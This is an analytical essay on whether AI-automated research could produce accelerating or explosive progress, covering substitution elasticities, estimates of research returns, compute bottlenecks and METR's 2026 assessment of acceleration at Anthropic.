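Economists use the elasticity of substitution, here e, to measure how easily work on one task can replace work on another. If e is 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and extra work on one can't replace any work on another. If e is 1, as in the condition for partial automation, more machine work always adds something substantial. Aghion and colleagues think e is realistically below 1. If e were above 1, human researchers would not be essential, and investment in machines alone would lead to explosive growth even without further automation.

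When e is below 1, the tasks that improve slowest hold back the rest. The economist William Baumol observed the same effect between industries. Sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, shrink as a share of the economy, and slower ones expand. In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations of goods production, machines eventually do nearly every task, but workers still receive about two-thirds of income because the few tasks left to them are essential.

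There is a formula for how much difference this makes to research. If machines do a share α of research tasks at practically no cost, and people concentrate on the rest, then

maximum research effort = S/(1 − α)^(1/(1−e))

where S is the number of human researchers. With α at 90 per cent, research effort can be at most ten times what the people could do alone if e is 0, and 100 times if e is 0.5. With α at 99 per cent, the limits are 100 times and 10,000 times. Human bottlenecks therefore rule out infinity at any fixed level of automation, but they leave room for a very large jump.

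Aghion and colleagues show that if φ is below 1, a single increase in automation raises the level of technology without changing its long-run growth rate. Growth stays higher only if automation continues. If machines take over 5 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year and e is 0.5, maximum research effort rises by about 10 per cent a year. With a β of 2.9 and a λ of 1, technology then grows steadily at about 3.4 per cent a year, which is faster than today, even if the number of researchers is constant.

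### Cheaper machines and more capable ones

Aghion and colleagues take the pace of automation as given. Tadepalli makes it depend on progress in AI itself, and distinguishes two effects of better technology. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on automated tasks, and it rises as A^η. Capability is the share of tasks that machines can do at all, and the share left to people shrinks as A^(−μ). With a fixed number of researchers and computers, progress accelerates in the long run only if both of these hold:

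λ·η > β and λ·μ > (1 − e)·β

Imagine a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers and computers that can do the work of 10,000 more. If machines can do 90 per cent of tasks, e is 0 and only efficiency improves, the people doing the last tenth limit the laboratory to the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, however efficient the machines become. If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, the laboratory has the equivalent of only 11,000 researchers even when machines can do everything, because it has to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

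The weaker of the two effects therefore determines the long-run outcome. The second condition does not apply to the software loop with full automation, because no tasks remain for people. But Tadepalli also shows that growth can accelerate towards a blow-up without full automation, if the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking fast enough. This qualifies Aghion and colleagues' conclusion about bottlenecks but does not contradict it, because they assumed that automation proceeds at a fixed pace.

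Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizons that the evaluator METR estimates for AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli infers from the lengths of 96 test tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets machines do about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. The resulting returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both have to exceed 1. When Tadepalli varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of cases, and efficiency was the weaker effect in 80 per cent.

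As Tadepalli says, the 49 per cent is not a probability. The return to capability also depends on METR's choice of test tasks, which may include fewer long projects than real research does. But it has some room for error, because it would still be about 1.4 if each doubling of the horizon automated only 30 per cent of the remaining work, the bottom of Tadepalli's range. The return to efficiency has almost no room for error, so the finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more convincing than any estimate of whether progress will explode.

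### Do these arguments need Kauffman's threshold?

The condition r > 1 is a threshold for a parameter, not for the number of kinds of goods in an economy, which none of these models includes. Automation gets an economy past the threshold by changing how existing technology contributes to new technology. A larger variety of goods doesn't necessarily change this. The American economy has millions of products and an r of about 0.3, whereas an AI company with one product could have an r above 1.

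Some of the models do have thresholds in the level of technology or automation. If machines make everything, capital grows only if s·A exceeds δ, so technology has to be good enough for machines to replace themselves before they wear out. This resembles Kauffman's self-sustaining economies, but the threshold is in productivity rather than variety. Partial automation produces another threshold, in the share of tasks that machines do. An economy could reach it gradually and then begin to accelerate, much as Kauffman imagines for diversity, even without adding any new kinds of goods.

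Combination could still matter by changing β. If a greater variety of components made each new idea easier to find, β would be lower and r higher. A modeller could add this effect to the idea production function, but would need to know how strongly variety affects the ease of discovery, and evidence that an economy lies above Kauffman's threshold would not show this.

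## What data on AI research show so far

AI research can accelerate without extra computers or staff only if r is above 1 and a shortage of computing power for experiments doesn't hold it back. Economists have tried to estimate r and the effect of such a shortage from short, patchy records. Since late 2026, some direct evidence has also come from inside a leading AI company.

### Estimates of r for AI software

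Researchers usually measure software quality by how much computing power a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If it needs half as much, quality has doubled. Dividing the growth rate of quality by the growth rate of research effort gives r, as in the earlier work on crops and chips.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill studied three fields of AI and measured effort by the number of papers published in each. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In another 2025 report, Davidson and Thomas Houlden chose a central value of 1.2. Tadepalli collected most of the estimates below, and Chan and colleagues give the interval for reinforcement learning,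 in which programs learn by trial and error.

| Source | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | above 1 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
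| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90 per cent intervals, while the ranges for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95 per cent intervals. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1, and none is entirely below 1. All the central estimates are much higher than the 0.3 for the American economy.

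Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. For example, language models use residual connections, which draw heavily on computer vision research that a count of language papers leaves out. So Ho and Whitfill also estimated effort from OpenAI's staff and computing spending. From late 2022, the company's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research spending, as they guess, combined effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, which makes r about 0.96.

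This second method also leaves out some contributors, such as academics whose ideas OpenAI uses. If academic research grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so did total effort, and the true r is higher than the estimate.

### Better algorithms or more computing power?

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress indirectly. They take the improvement in AI models, subtract what they think extra computing power alone would have achieved, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. This works only if an algorithm helps equally at every scale, and many do not. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones.

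Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme equation:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Suppose A stays at 1,000 while T rises from 10 to 100. Capability then rises from 100 to 10,000. An economist who divides capability by computing power gets 10 and then 100, and wrongly concludes that algorithms improved tenfold. If T had stayed at 10, even a millionfold improvement in algorithms would not have increased capability.

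Real algorithms are less extreme, but the choice of measure still makes a large difference. Tadepalli uses four estimates of yearly progress. The last column shows each estimate divided by the growth of AI laboratories' staff, about 2.4-fold a year.

| Measure of efficiency | Yearly gain | r |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
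| Training an image classifier to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The last row comes from experiments in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained old designs with and without individual innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. An r of 0.10 is probably too low, because an algorithm that helps only in large training runs is still useful to a company that already owns large computers. But we also can't assume that progress would have been as fast if computing power had stayed at its 2012 level.

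In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

### Are experiments a bottleneck?

Most of these estimates assume that AI researchers could keep adding to progress without more computers to run their experiments. Whether they could depends on the elasticity of substitution, e, this time between researchers and computing power. When e is high, researchers can make up for scarce computing by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones, but when e is 0, extra researchers would have no computing to work with.

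Ho and Whitfill show that this matters a lot even in the middle case, where e is 1. If two-thirds of research spending goes on computing, a 1 per cent increase in researchers raises research effort by only a third of 1 per cent. With a fixed number of computers, r has to be above 3 for progress to accelerate, and none of the central estimates is that high. In one example, Chan and colleagues set computing limits aside for simplicity and get a tenfold speed-up within 17 months. The same correction would reduce their λ from 1.40 to about 0.47, well below their β of 1.01, and growth would slow down.

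Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate e from what AI companies buy. If a company wants the most research for its money, then

ln(K/H) = e·ln(w/p) + constant

where K is computing power for research, H is the number of researchers, w is their wage and p is the price of computing. Suppose computing becomes half as expensive relative to researchers. A company with an e of 2 would quadruple its computing power per researcher, and one with an e of 0 would change nothing.

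The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, e, is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If this estimate is right, researchers and computing are good substitutes, and computing need not hold AI research back.

Their second version assumes that researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the best current models. What counts is then the number of such experiments a company can afford, which is K divided by T, the computing power it uses for training. The equation becomes

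ln(K/H) = e·ln(w/p) + (1 − e)·ln T + constant

With the same data, the estimate of e is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is indistinguishable from 0. If e is 0, extra researchers are useless without more experiments. Better algorithms don't relieve the shortage of experiments, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for full-size training in the same proportion. Research could then accelerate on a fixed number of computers only if φ were above 1. In that case, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

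Neither result is convincing. Computing became much cheaper over the decade while companies bought far more of it per employee, and the first version attributes the increase to the lower price. But companies also learned during those years that larger models work better, which would have led them to buy more computing even if the price had not fallen.

The second version has a more serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research computing, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of full-size experiments is constant. It also makes K equal to T divided by 3, so the equation largely regresses T on itself. This pushes the coefficient on ln T towards 1, and e towards 0, whatever the companies actually did.

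Later evidence has weakened the assumption further. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. A different ratio would not matter if it had been the same every year, but nobody has shown that it was.

Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving similar results, but one of them changes the conclusion. When they calculate computing prices differently, the first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89. Any value below 1 puts a ceiling on what extra researchers can achieve with a fixed number of computers. If researchers and computing initially matter equally, unlimited researchers can multiply research effort by at most

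2^(e/(1−e))

The limit on the speedup is 2-fold if e is 0.5, about 30-fold if e is 0.83, and about 300-fold if e is 0.89. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses the middle case, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That would rule out a lasting acceleration but still allow a very large increase in the pace of progress.

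Cunningham and colleagues call the existing estimates of e inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing whether algorithms found in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can get by with small experiments. Only companies with very large computers can run the second test at full scale.

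### How much research does a better model add?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by looking at how much research effort rises when a company starts using a better model. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Raising a model's score by one point takes algorithms that are roughly 15 per cent better. If r is 1, that requires 15 per cent more research effort, so the loop sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

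The actual gain is estimated at about 9 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025 that brought no clear gain in productivity. Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. The staff probably exaggerated, so the true figure is likely to be lower.

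The threshold depends on r, so this is less reassuring than it seems. With Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.89 for language models, a point would need to add only about 8 per cent, so 9 per cent would be enough. With an r of 0.5, it would need to add about 31 per cent. The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which the gain per point has probably been rising, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

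The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, Anthropic staff who used the company's best unreleased model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If these estimates are accurate, the doubling would pass the 15 per cent threshold provided the newer model was less than about 4.5 points better than Mythos 5.

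There are good reasons not to take staff estimates of AI speedups literally. METR (2026), in a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People also find it hard to judge how long work would have taken without AI. Even when everyone codes faster, the slowest essential tasks limit how much the whole company speeds up.

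Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR reasons that if coding originally took half of an engineer's time and the rest of the job were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that other work sped up too, or that engineers now write code that once wouldn't have seemed worth the effort. In the second case, research has gained much less than the count implies.

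### Inside Anthropic

The best direct evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives their range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times.

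The figure is based largely on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier Anthropic document gave the speed-up as 1.7 times but left out the newest unreleased models.

METR's researchers attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though they stressed that this share was very uncertain. They were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Staff told them that AI mostly helps human researchers and rarely makes important advances by itself.

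Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the cuts by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a reasonable motive, but the cuts leave the public relying on the judgement of METR's researchers, who disagreed among themselves about some of the evidence (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*).

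METR also gives reasons why the estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may improve faster on these than on others. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. But the speed-up could grow as AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in this conclusion.

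Even so, a doubling is hard to dismiss. The lower end of the range is still above 1, and the estimate uses measured scores, while earlier evidence relied on what staff believed. The estimate is much weaker evidence about r, which determines what happens after the doubling, because better tools can double the pace of research whether r is 0.5 or 1.5.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which can be met by either an observed speed-up or a company forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is therefore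 evidence of what the company expects, and adds no new measurement to METR's.

### Counting automated work

Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Anthropic calculated these shares by sorting its work into 378 kinds of task and weighting each by the staff time it took. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

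The formula for partial automation gives a rough idea of how much 26 per cent automation could raise research effort. The increase is at most 1.35-fold if tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and at most 1.8-fold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. These figures are compatible with METR's doubling because AI also helps with the tasks that people still do, which the formula leaves out.

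The formula also implies that the limit rises faster as the automated share grows. With the same elasticity of 0.5, going from 1 to 26 per cent raises the limit from about 1.02 to 1.8, while going from 70 to 95 per cent would raise it from 11 to 400. But the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. Anthropic has not published the list of tasks or said how far it has automated each one, so outside economists can't tell whether the remaining 74 per cent is routine work that AI will soon take over or decisions that it handles badly.

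### A burst of mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Mowshowitz says in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. About 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

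The release shows that AI can do a great deal of original research in at least one field. It does not measure returns to research, because it is a single batch from a single model. The model made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems, which is a measure of its ability at that time. To estimate λ, we would need to know how many more problems it solves with twice as many attempts. To estimate φ, we would need to know whether giving it the new proofs helps it with the 3,600 or so problems that remain. These may be harder, in which case a second attempt would produce fewer results.

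The feedback loop is also incomplete, because most of the theorems that better AI produced don't help improve AI further. A burst of discoveries in mathematics is therefore compatible with any value of r for AI research.

Three weeks before the release, Cunningham and colleagues had suggested that progress might accelerate first in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise the output of the economy. Narrow capabilities are enough for the software loop, so AI could keep getting better at improving its own test scores while its usefulness in a hospital or a building firm grows at the old pace. The mathematics results are consistent with this, but also with a general acceleration that is easiest to see in mathematics.

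### Forecasts and the wider economy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All of its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory.

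On the same day, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They also expect capabilities to improve quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that the effects of AI will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. They see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones.

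Both could be right, because AI could reach the forecast capabilities in the laboratory while change outside it remains slow. They disagree more directly about AI research itself. If choosing what to investigate is open-ended work, the gap that Kapoor and his co-authors describe could hold back the automation that the AI Futures Project expects. The existing evidence can't settle this. METR measured its doubling on well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence for when AI will replace the best researchers, whose work includes deciding which tasks to specify.

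So far, the wider economy looks more like what Kapoor and his co-authors would expect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for the whole economy in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, growth explodes if information and computers can replace other inputs easily enough. Before a singularity, productivity growth should speed up and capital's share of income should rise. Most of his tests came out negative. Where the trends pointed towards a singularity, it was about a century away, and he concluded that it was not near.

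Cunningham and colleagues and METR have since looked for acceleration at the AI companies themselves rather than in national statistics. The survey of executives suggests that Nordhaus's productivity tests would still show little sign of an explosion. But those tests could not have detected the acceleration that METR found, because one company's research is a tiny part of the economy. If progress accelerates first in narrow capabilities, national statistics will be among the last places where it shows. Nordhaus's tests are therefore more useful for finding out whether AI is transforming the economy than for detecting a feedback loop in AI research early.

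### Telling a single jump from a feedback loop

A company that adopts a better tool can speed up once, then either keep the new pace or gradually slow down again. In a self-reinforcing process, each improvement raises the pace again. At first, the two patterns look the same. Mowshowitz notes that, based only on the public models, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise progressed at its old rate. The unreleased models make that argument harder to defend, but they cover only a few extra months.

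If the feedback is strong, another year of data might settle the question. Suppose software used to triple in quality every year, its pace of improvement has just doubled, and AI now does all the research on a fixed number of computers. The table shows the pace a year later, relative to the original pace.

| λ − β | Pace a year later |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.2 times |
| 0 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 2.6 times |
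| 0.39 | 14 times |

The last row uses the value from Chan and colleagues, and an acceleration that large would be obvious. But METR's current range, from 1.3 to 3 times, would include both the second and third rows, so weak feedback could go undetected for years.

A real feedback loop could also stop early. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI improves some parts of the work but not others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million, and making it a hundred times cheaper cuts it to $50.5 million. Progress may accelerate at first, but efficiency can at most double until AI also improves the other process. So it would help to know which algorithms AI is improving. Gains in running models cheaply, which are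 quick to check, are weaker evidence of a lasting loop than gains in the basic design of models.

Outside researchers also need to know how much the companies' other inputs are growing, because staff, computers and spending on data have all increased rapidly and could speed up progress without any feedback. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and how much computing they use to train new models. Figures for training are scarce after 2024, and there are almost none for the cost of running AI systems that do research.

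The most informative experiment would be a randomised trial inside a company. Some teams would get the newest model while others kept the previous one, and all would have the same number of people and computers. The difference in what they discover would show how much research a given improvement in AI adds. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether that gain is rising towards the level at which progress sustains itself. The teams would have to work on real research problems, not only on tests with checkable answers, because AI may be much less helpful with real research.

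Companies could also record Ord's generation time, the length of each round of the loop. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If rounds shrink from months to weeks and each round still brings the same gain, progress will become several times faster, even before anyone has a reliable estimate of r.
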